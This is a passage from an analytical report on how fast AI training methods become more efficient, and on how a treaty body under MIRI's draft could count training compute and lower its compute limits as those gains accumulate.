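Scher's main critic in the comments on his post was Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Shah first argued that the results came mostly from two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods. Later developers could then match those models with far less compute, even if their own methods weren't especially good. Scher removed both models and ran the analysis again. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but pointed out that the mean had fallen a lot for the removal of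 two data points.

Shah's broader complaint was that the results vary too much with choices that should hardly matter. For example, when Scher used only the models with the most reliable compute estimates, the median was 13-fold a year and the weighted mean 47-fold. When he included every model with an estimate, they were 70-fold and 55-fold. Scher replied that he had no confidence in any particular number, but that nearly all the results were well above threefold. Shah agreed that threefold is too low for the catch-up gain.

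Errors in the compute figures push the estimated efficiency gains upward. Each trend line runs through the models with the least compute, so a compute figure that is too low can set the trend, while one that is too high is usually excluded. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200-fold a year because of a couple of wrong entries in the database. Figures for closed models are uncertain too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote that public estimates for the company's models had typically been too high.

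Scher also lists as a weakness that Artificial Analysis had only estimated the test scores of some older models. Another commenter thought he should have given this more attention. Scher answered that the results look similar with models from July 2024 onward, most of which Artificial Analysis had tested itself. Those models give a median of 17-fold and a weighted mean of 71-fold.

It is harder to rule out that newer models score well because developers trained them for the tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checks for this by comparing models' capabilities on benchmarks that AI companies advertise with their capabilities on benchmarks the companies do not mention. Measured capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the difference were real, it would equal roughly a doubling of training compute at the paper's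 k. That would noticeably reduce a sixfold yearly gain, but it is too small to explain the gap between 3-fold and 57-fold. The check would also miss any distortion that affects both sets of benchmarks equally.

Scher and Shah disagreed most over the compute that models use to answer. Scher tested reasoning models at their highest effort, so the models needed less training compute to reach each threshold partly because they used more compute to answer. Shah thought this makes training compute a poor measure of what a capability costs. Scher answered that the cost of running a model is small next to the budgets of many dangerous actors, and cited a study in which AI-written cyberattacks cost about $24 per success. Shah replied that today's models are far from catastrophic abilities, and that running costs matter for the work they can currently do.

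Scher's way of counting is more useful for setting a limit on training compute. A developer under the limit could use as much compute for answering as it could afford, so the estimate should include abilities that come from long reasoning. But those abilities shouldn't count as evidence that training itself became that much more efficient. Once models reason at length, further gains of this kind will require more and more compute for each answer.

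### Falling prices as a cross-check

The price of using AI models gives a partly independent measure, because a model that costs less to run is often smaller, and smaller models usually take less compute to train. Epoch AI found that raw prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score, and Scher's analysis of the price per token gave a median of 37-fold.

Most of these figures are poor guides to efficiency. The price per token doesn't account for the many more tokens that reasoning models write, and companies also cut prices to compete. Prices can therefore fall much faster than training methods improve. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that the cost of near-frontier performance had fallen two- to threefold in eight days, after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04 per task, against $2.75 for a slightly better Anthropic model.

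*The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the cost of completing a whole benchmark, which takes the number of tokens into account. The cost of a given score fell about 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The paper then looks only at open models, whose prices stay close to cost because many companies can host them and compete. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, it attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms.

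*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a more exact figure of 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75, for a fixed score on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. The paper notes that this is close to the pre-training estimate of Ho and colleagues and treats the two as agreeing.

The agreement provides only limited support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the matching figures measure different things, and attributes most of the price decline to distillation. Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting running costs tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. Prices could therefore fall while the compute needed for training rose. Scher took the price evidence as a small reason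 to favour rates below 20-fold to 60-fold, and it probably deserves no more weight than that.

### Which differences are real

Much of the gap between 3-fold and 10-fold arises because Ho and colleagues counted only pre-training, while the newer studies include some post-training. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that early reasoning models had brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on benchmarks such as GPQA. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares this gain with that of the transformer. Scher's data cover about two and a half years, and a tenfold gain spread over that time would be about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by a threefold annual gain in pre-training gives about 7.5-fold. The calculation is crude, since reasoning helps much more on some tests than on others, but the result is close to the middle of the newer estimates without assuming faster gains in pre-training. It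 also suggests that part of the faster progress in those estimates came from a single advance, which may not recur every year.

Distillation is another real difference. It raises the catch-up gain but not the frontier gain, because a distilled model does not exceed the model it learned from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its larger model's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. Companies seldom disclose distillation, so its effect on the published figures is hard to determine.

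The rate also differs by task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 models and model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that a given amount of pre-training compute could reach. It fits these ceilings to earlier models and tests them on later ones. On four of six benchmarks the ceilings held to within 2%, but in mathematical reasoning the ceiling kept rising. These results are hard to reconcile with very fast gains across all abilities. A single yearly rate would probably be too high for some abilities and too low for others.

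Estimates above about 20-fold a year look mostly like noise. They come from trend lines fitted to few models over short periods with uncertain compute figures, and they change a lot when one model is added or removed. Comparing a typical older model with a newer one gives much less extreme results. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, compared GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute and did substantially better on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. That comparison implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

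Ho also points out that high rates compound quickly. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the newer methods about a million times as efficient, even though the two designs are fairly similar. A sixtyfold yearly gain would make them more than ten billion times as efficient. Better data may explain part of such a gap, but Ho is not sure it explains enough. His best guess is still tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

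*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and two co-authors, measures capability by how long a person would need to do the tasks a model can complete. Its estimate of algorithmic efficiency gains is about 3.5-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it is based on | Yearly gain | Published range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet on images | 1.7-fold | none |
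| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Small experiments, extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP | 2.2-fold | none |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition (halving time 8.95 months, interval 3.6 to 25.4) | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 10 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, k from all models | Test scores of frontier models | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, pre-training only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
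| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models, adjusted for hardware | 3-fold | none |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Same kind of price data, fixed GPQA Diamond score | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks completed | 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Dario Amodei | Personal guess | 4-fold | none |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Test scores of frontier models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
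| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct check | Least compute at a fixed capability | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Ho for Epoch AI | Judgement, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, median | Least compute at a fixed score | 16-fold | none |
| Scher, overall view | Judgement, catch-up | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, regression with dates | Test scores of all models | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
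| Scher, weighted mean | Least compute at a fixed score | 57-fold | none |

The ranges are not directly comparable, since some are confidence intervals, some show the spread between methods and some are personal judgements. The rows are also not independent, because several use the same database of compute estimates and Ho worked on three of the studies.

Official summaries still rely on the older evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a gain of roughly 2-fold to 6-fold a year, from a 2024 study. That may be about right for pre-training, but a technical body that used such a figure to keep existing abilities out of reach would probably lower its limit too slowly.

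### What happened to the September 2026 forecast

Scher attached a prediction to his estimate. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index and took about 3.8×10^24 FLOP to train. He predicted that by 29 September 2026 the most efficient model to reach a score of 65 would need about 1.9×10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, with an 80% interval from 1.9×10^22 to 1.9×10^24. Shah predicted 3×10^23, about a 13-fold reduction, with an interval from 6×10^22 to 10^24. Their forecasts were close, but Shah expected the result to overstate real progress in methods.

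The index changed before the date arrived, when the next version dropped three of the older benchmarks, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score fell to 32.9, according to the copy of the data in Design for Online's *DeepSeek*, although the model was the same. LLMBase lists it at 25.4 on what appears to be a later version of the index. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis gave more weight to agentic tasks, and in September it removed GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly mastered it. Version 5.0 replaced the whole series in the autumn.

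A score of 65 therefore came to mean something very different. On 6 August 2026 the top model on the index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, had a score of 63. Taken literally, the forecast would have required a small training run to beat that model, which neither Scher nor Shah had in mind.

The fair test is to find the most efficient model that matches DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the same benchmarks. One candidate is Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which scored 52 in August (Willison, 2026), far above either of the older model's revised scores. Alibaba does not appear to have published the model's training compute, but it can be roughly estimated. If the model uses all of its 27 billion parameters for every token, and trained on 18 trillion tokens as Qwen2.5-72B did, training would have taken about 2.9×10^24 FLOP. That is only slightly less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp needed, and above both forecast intervals. It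 would meet Scher's central figure only if it had trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens. However, Qwen 3.8 27B is much better than the forecast required, and a weaker model might have matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with far less compute.

The forecast therefore remains unresolved. It could be tested on Epoch AI's capability index, which grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and on which DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scores 144. This would require finding the model that reached that score by 29 September 2026 with the least training compute. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, and it would depend on knowing how much compute the small models used.

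## Would the same gains appear in training runs kept below a limit?

Nearly all the rates in the last section come from a period when developers were also using far more compute each year. A treaty would end that growth for the largest runs. If better methods help mainly because runs keep getting larger, progress under a limit would be slower, and a technical body that relied on the old rates would lower the limit too far. Progress could also be faster, since researchers who can't train larger models would try harder to improve small ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could not address the question, because too few of its model families spanned a wide range of compute. The best evidence on the role of scale comes from experiments on small models.

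### Testing improvements one at a time

Hans Gundlach and six co-authors ran such experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all versions could achieve.

Most components had little effect. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the numbers inside the network before each layer instead of after it. AdamW, a newer procedure for adjusting the parameters, gave a 1.67-fold gain over an older one. Rotary encoding, a better way of encoding word order, gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function gave 1.17-fold. The schedule for shrinking the training steps made a difference of less than 5%.

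Gundlach's team found that separate gains did not multiply when they compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the main design for language models before 2017. Multiplying the gains, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold advantage, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. The team also reverted four components of the transformer at once, which should have reduced efficiency 3.55-fold but reduced it only 1.33-fold. They compare putting an old component into a modern model to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributes. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, since comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7-fold for the four components and 5.9-fold for the whole change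 from the LSTM.

Some improvements are hard to test in tiny models, so the team took estimates from other papers. Mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the network for each token, give a gain of about 2-fold, better data about 3-fold, and better ways of splitting text into tokens about 1.6-fold. Multiplied by the 7.9-fold gain, these give a total of about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues extrapolated for roughly the same period.

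### An advantage that grows with scale

To look for the missing gains, the team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each design's best results. After subtracting 1.9, the part of the loss that no model can remove, they found that the remaining loss fell as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for the version with the four older components. The two curves are almost parallel, so those four changes help about equally at every size tested.

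The LSTM's exponent was only 0.067, so it falls further behind as runs grow. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a harder target of 4.4. The exponents imply that a tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

The other scale-dependent change was the Chinchilla law, which corrected an earlier rule by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. The earlier rule wastes little compute in small runs but much more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues' formula implies that correcting it reduces the compute needed about 3.4-fold at the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about 18-fold at the Strict Threshold of 10^24. These figures assume that developers had followed Kaplan's rule, which is unclear for many models. Ho and colleagues estimated a much smaller gain for a run the size of PaLM's.

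The team then extrapolated their curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023. At that scale, the total gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7-fold and everything else for 2.6-fold. Because these factors multiply, their shares are compared on a logarithmic scale, where the first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

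The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so the total is much less certain than the results of the small experiments. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the result measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Few researchers have studied how best to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in all these variations.

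Other work suggests that scale matters even more. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research group Forethought in August 2026, cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts designs grows with compute. They put it at 7-fold for 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold for 10^20 FLOP, whereas Gundlach's team assumed a constant twofold gain. Some improvements help small runs more than large ones, and filtering the training data may be one of them. Reinforcement learning drove much of the recent progress in post-training, but nobody has measured how its gain depends on scale.

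### Why the measured rate depends on the starting point

When an improvement's value grows with scale, a developer can appear to make steady progress without finding anything new. Suppose that a run of 10^22 FLOP using method B performs as well as a run using method A with ten times as much compute, and that this advantage doubles whenever the run becomes ten times larger. A developer adopts B in the first year, never changes it, and makes its runs ten times larger each year.

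| Year | Training run | Gain measured against A | Gain measured against B | Gain against A if runs stay at 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^22 FLOP | 10-fold | none | 10-fold |
| 2 | 10^23 | 20-fold | none | 10-fold |
| 3 | 10^24 | 40-fold | none | 10-fold |

Efficiency doubles every year when measured against A but never changes when measured against B, and the growth disappears under a fixed limit. Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with real designs. Across a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to ordinary transformers, because the mixture-of-experts design gives the same twofold advantage over them each year.

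A treaty body would need to know how much methods have improved since the limit took effect, in training runs of the size the limit permits. Estimates that start from the methods of 2012 don't measure this, because they include the growing value of the transformer. Every developer already uses the transformer, and its value would stop growing once training runs stopped growing.

Two attempts to separate the effects had similar results. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, summarise Gundlach's results as a gain of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Forethought used figures from an earlier version of the study and found that efficiency doubled every 7 months (3.3-fold a year) from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but would have doubled every 13 months (1.9-fold a year) if compute had stayed at 10^18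 FLOP. The slower rate comes almost entirely from the transformer, so future gains would be lower still without another discovery of that size.

Holding capability constant for five years would mean lowering a limit of 10^24 FLOP to about 1.3×10^23 if efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year, or to 10^22, the Monitored Threshold, if it improves 2.5-fold a year. Neither rate was measured directly for runs of 10^24 FLOP. Such runs are large enough to benefit from most of the scale-dependent improvements found so far, so the limit would only stop those improvements from becoming more valuable each year, not force developers back to the weak methods of small-scale research.

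### Improvements that work in small runs

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, 2025) sorted seven well-known innovations by whether they need large amounts of compute. They estimated each one's compute-equivalent gain from published results, then tested five of them in two small versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Each test ran for 50,000 training steps. A compute-equivalent gain below 1 means the innovation made training less efficient.

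| Innovation | Classed as needing large runs? | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | yes | 20 to 50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | yes | 7 to 11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | yes | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | yes | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position encoding | no | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
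| Layer normalisation | no | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | no | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three combined | no | none given | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The innovations with the largest published gains need large training runs, as Gundlach's results would suggest. But a few that work at any size gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold, so a compute limit would not stop progress altogether.

The experiments are weak evidence for the classification. The larger model was only about twice the size of the smaller one, and the innovations classified as working equally well at every scale helped it much less than the smaller one. In the reported figures, sparse attention and multi-query attention never beat the baseline, so the tests don't show that they help in larger runs. One of those figures looks wrong, though, because sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model,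 which should have given a figure above 1.

FlashAttention barely changes the FLOP count, but it cut training time by a fifth to a third by making better use of the chips' memory. Treaty members would not need to lower a FLOP limit because of such a gain. The gain would still matter for clusters too small to be monitored, because the same sixteen chips could finish a larger run in the same time.

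Sanderson and colleagues also point to DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train on chips weakened to meet American export rules. Meta's comparable Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million chip-hours on better chips. Restricted hardware therefore does not prevent large efficiency gains, though DeepSeek-V3's training run still exceeded the draft treaty's limit.

### Whether the older estimate is too high

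Scale dependence is one reason to doubt that the threefold figure would hold under a limit. Another is the statistical bias that Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, sees in the formula of Ho and colleagues. He adds a term for the differences between developers, which the formula ignores. If model size is ignored, the formula becomes:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − b(Y − Y0) − βε

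As before, L is the loss, D the amount of data, β the benefit of more data and b the yearly improvement. The new term ε is how much better a developer's methods are than the average for that year. The rate of progress is b/β, so an error in β makes the estimated rate wrong even if b is right.

Researchers can't observe ε, and developers decide how much data to use partly based on how good their methods are. If those with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes part of the methods' effect to the data, so it overestimates β and underestimates progress. The reverse happens if a developer with better methods can lead the market with a modest run while its rivals compensate with larger ones.

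Whitfill suspects that progress is overstated, because experiments with fixed methods put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. The exponential rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so a β nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. With the higher β, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 1.13-fold, and a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall only to 8.9×10^23 after a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

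He also simulated the bias, using the dates and data amounts from the original study and a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when better methods tended to go with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they tended to go with less (a correlation of −0.5). The exact numbers depend on how much developers are assumed to differ, but the bias could be large in either direction.

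The full ninefold correction is probably too strong. If methods had improved 1.13-fold a year, the total gain between 2012 and 2023 would have been less than fourfold, but Gundlach's team measured a 7.9-fold gain even in tiny models. Their experiments avoid the problem Whitfill identified because the researchers set the compute themselves. His argument also applies to nearly all estimates drawn from published models, including the newer ones based on test scores.

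### What happens when compute stops growing

A limit could also slow the research that produces better methods, because researchers need compute for their experiments. Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker modelled this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They write the speed of progress as:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−θ) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and θ sets how much harder ideas become to find as methods improve. When E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/θ times that rate. If compute grows half as fast, so does efficiency, and the length of task that AI systems can complete then also grows half as fast.

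The model fits past data, in which compute and task length both grew steadily. It also predicts that task length rises with training compute at the same rate in every model family, and the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families roughly match this prediction. Whitfill and his co-authors consider this evidence supportive but not decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains level off somewhat in the largest models. Using OpenAI's spending plans, they forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the past trend suggests.

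A treaty might stop compute growth altogether, in which case efficiency in the model would still improve, but more and more slowly. Suppose that efficiency was growing threefold a year when experimental compute froze, that λ is 1, and that λ/θ is 0.95, a value the paper takes from earlier work on OpenAI. Efficiency would double in the first year, then reach about four times its starting level after three years and eleven times after ten. If it had instead kept tripling every year, it would have grown 59,000-fold in ten years.

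That calculation probably overstates what a limit on single runs would do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. Developers could keep expanding their experiments below the limit unless the treaty also restricted their chips or their research. The model also assumes that compute is the only bottleneck. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of compute then slows progress by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model still assumes that AI researchers could not make progress with fixed compute.

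### Why gains could be faster under a limit

Developers could distil the first models trained under a treaty from much stronger ones, because the draft leaves existing models in use. Distillation would help less as small models approached the best of the older ones.

Companies also have unpublished methods. The value of these methods at small scale is unknown, and a developer could use them in smaller runs without new research. To an outside observer, this would look like a sudden jump in efficiency, even if the methods were years old.

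A limit would also change what researchers look for. Cunningham and colleagues offer two explanations for the scale dependence that Gundlach's team found. Better algorithms may need more compute to be useful, in which case capability would stall once compute stopped growing. Or researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were preparing for large runs. If so, under a limit they would turn to methods that suit small runs, as some university groups already do. Progress at training small models is some evidence that this works. The time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to better algorithms. That is about 2.5-fold a year at a small, fixed target, well above the 1.5-fold they take from Gundlach's experiments. Training time also falls when software makes better use of chips, so the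 saving in FLOP is probably smaller.

Researchers have discovered many important methods with small compute budgets. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute went into developing 36 pre-training innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or on no more than eight H100s, which is half the number of chips that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored facilities. Researchers also discovered the transformer, the most valuable scale-dependent method of the past decade, in very small runs. The experiments in the original paper took about 4×10^19 FLOP on eight older chips.

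Barnett counts only published experiments, which leaves out failures and later tests at larger scale, and he does not cover closed companies. The compute used to develop innovations has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would need 10^24 FLOP in total, and strict limits would begin to slow research. But he expects researchers to adapt by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones earlier.

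AI systems could also do more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would sustain itself without more people or compute if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since early 2025 is 9%, which relies on a survey in which engineers probably overstated how much AI helped them. The effect seems to be strengthening, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that development at Anthropic has sped up. So far, AI agents working alone run out of ideas quickly. When tested on speeding up a small model's training, they found improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending.

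### How much a research ban would change

MIRI's draft would prohibit most of this research. Scher and colleagues call such a ban "normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary for three reasons. Steady threefold progress each year would eventually make consumer computers dangerous. A single discovery like the transformer could bring years of progress with little warning. And methods outside today's deep learning might need far less compute.

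Forethought argues that scale dependence weakens the case for the ban, because if most past gains relied on growing compute, a limit on training would hold back progress by itself. This is a fair objection to the argument from steady progress, since the threefold rate is probably too high for runs of a fixed size. It does little to weaken the other two arguments. Gundlach's results suggest that progress comes mostly from rare, large changes, which makes it more important to guard against a sudden jump, and they don't cover methods that no one has invented yet.

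Inspectors could enforce the ban in monitored runs by checking that developers used only approved methods, which would stop companies from bringing in unpublished ones. Research on a few chips would be much harder to detect. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, and on there being few people with the necessary skills, probably only thousands or tens of thousands. The shortage of skilled people will matter less if existing models can do the research themselves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that AI able to automate much of its own development would require controls on running models as well as on training them, but their draft focuses on training.

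If the ban held, efficiency would probably improve quickly at first through distillation, then much more slowly than threefold a year. If it failed, the rate would depend mainly on how well AI systems can do research with limited compute, and the record from 2012 to 2025 contains almost no evidence about that.

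## How would effective compute be counted and turned into a new limit?

If training methods keep improving under a treaty, the technical body will have to convert the efficiency gains into a lower compute limit. It first needs a rule for counting the FLOP in a training run. Any computation that the rule leaves out will later look like an improvement in methods, because developers will seem to reach the same capability with less compute.

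### Which operations count

In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters. The definition covers pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, large searches for good training settings, and self-play, in which a model generates its own practice material. It doesn't mention synthetic data (training material that a model generated).

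A treaty body could borrow more detailed rules from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how developers should count training compute under the AI Act. Their general principle is that developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, and their list of exclusions may change.

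| Computation | European Commission | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Counts | No rule, except for self-play |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | Does not count | No rule |
| Training several models and merging their parameters | Counts for all of them | No rule |
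| Training the teacher model in distillation | Does not count | A separate run with its own limit |
| Failed experiments | Do not count | Separate runs, though a large search for settings counts |
| Testing a finished model | Does not count | Outside the definition |

The rule on synthetic data can decide whether a run is legal. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train needs about 10^11 FLOP to produce a token, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). Generating a trillion tokens of training text with it would take about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the Strict Threshold. If the developer keeps only the best tenth of the text, getting a trillion usable tokens means generating ten trillion, which takes about 10^24 FLOP and uses up the whole threshold. The Commission counts the rejected samples because the developer had to generate them to select the best ones.

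In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, but include the compute used to generate data that depends on the current state of the model in training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself. Generating one move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP and training on it took only about 10^11, so counting only the parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the computation.

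Distillation is harder to handle. Neither the Commission nor MIRI's draft adds the teacher's training compute to the student's total, and Erben and colleagues explain that nobody can work out how much of the teacher's compute contributes to the student's abilities. But under a treaty, the teacher could be an older model that took far more compute to train than the limit allows. If the technical body ignores the teacher's compute, distillation will raise the measured catch-up gain and the limit will have to fall sooner. The body could instead leave distillation off its list of approved techniques, which would stop it in monitored runs but not in runs below 10^22 FLOP.

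The draft also sets its limits per run, whereas the Commission counts all the compute that goes into a model. Under the draft, a developer could put the same model through a hundred training runs of 9×10^21 FLOP each. The runs would total 9×10^23 FLOP, nine times the Strict Post-training Threshold, but none would need approval. Counting cumulative compute for each model would prevent this.

That post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is well below what some models have used, but it still allows training that improves a model. By Erben and colleagues' figure, DeepSeek-R1 used about 20% of its compute on post-training, which is roughly 8×10^23 FLOP, or eight times the limit. Yet they estimate that one round of preference training, which teaches a model to favour better-rated answers, took only about 5×10^20 FLOP for Tülu 405B, a very large open model. That round raised the model's average score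 from 58.2 to 61.2. The European rules are looser. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for DeepSeek-V3 would be 10^24 FLOP.

### Number formats and measurement error

AI chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits (the formats FP32, FP16 and FP8), and halving the number of bits typically doubles the number of operations a chip can perform per second. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would count either the operations performed or the equivalent number of FP16 operations, whichever is higher. A run of 10^24 FP32 operations would count as 2×10^24 and be illegal, while 10^24 operations in FP16 or FP8 would count as 10^24. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its format.

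The draft is probably stricter on FP32 than it needs to be, since Erben and colleagues report that FP32 training gives only marginally better models for the same number of operations. The "whichever is higher" clause is more useful for low precision. Without it, a developer could switch from FP16 to FP8 and legally perform twice as many operations. The gap would be larger for more extreme formats. Erben and colleagues estimate from energy use that a design with one-bit parameters could need the equivalent of 0.16 operations per parameter and token, while ordinary training needs about six. Counting such a run by its energy use would make it look almost 40 times smaller.

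Developers can estimate their total in two ways. One is to multiply parameters by tokens by six, as Ho and colleagues did. The other uses the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the peak speed of a chip and U the average share of that speed the chips achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At half the chips' peak speed, the training used about 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

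The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. This suits a threshold that triggers paperwork, but a ban needs more care. If a developer reports exactly 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be 1.3×10^24. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that extra 30% equals about three months of gains. The two methods' estimates also differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average in Erben and colleagues' sample. Inspectors could ask for both estimates and require the higher one to stay under the limit.

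### From counted FLOP to effective compute

Suppose a developer plans a run of 4×10^23 FLOP, and methods have become three times as efficient since the treaty began. The run's effective compute is 1.2×10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the original limit of 10^24. The technical body could get the same result by dividing the limit by three and comparing the planned 4×10^23 FLOP with the new limit of about 3.3×10^23.

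Multiplying each run's compute by its own factor would let the body treat techniques differently. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* applies this idea to model expansion, in which a developer starts a large model from the parameters of a smaller one. The technique saves 20% to 76% of the compute, a multiplier of 1.25 to about 4, and the paper suggests halving the legal threshold for developers who use it. But a developer who uses several techniques would need a combined multiplier, and experiments by Gundlach's team showed that separate gains don't simply multiply. Dividing the limit by a single number is cruder but leaves less to dispute, and the body could still refuse to approve an unusually efficient technique.

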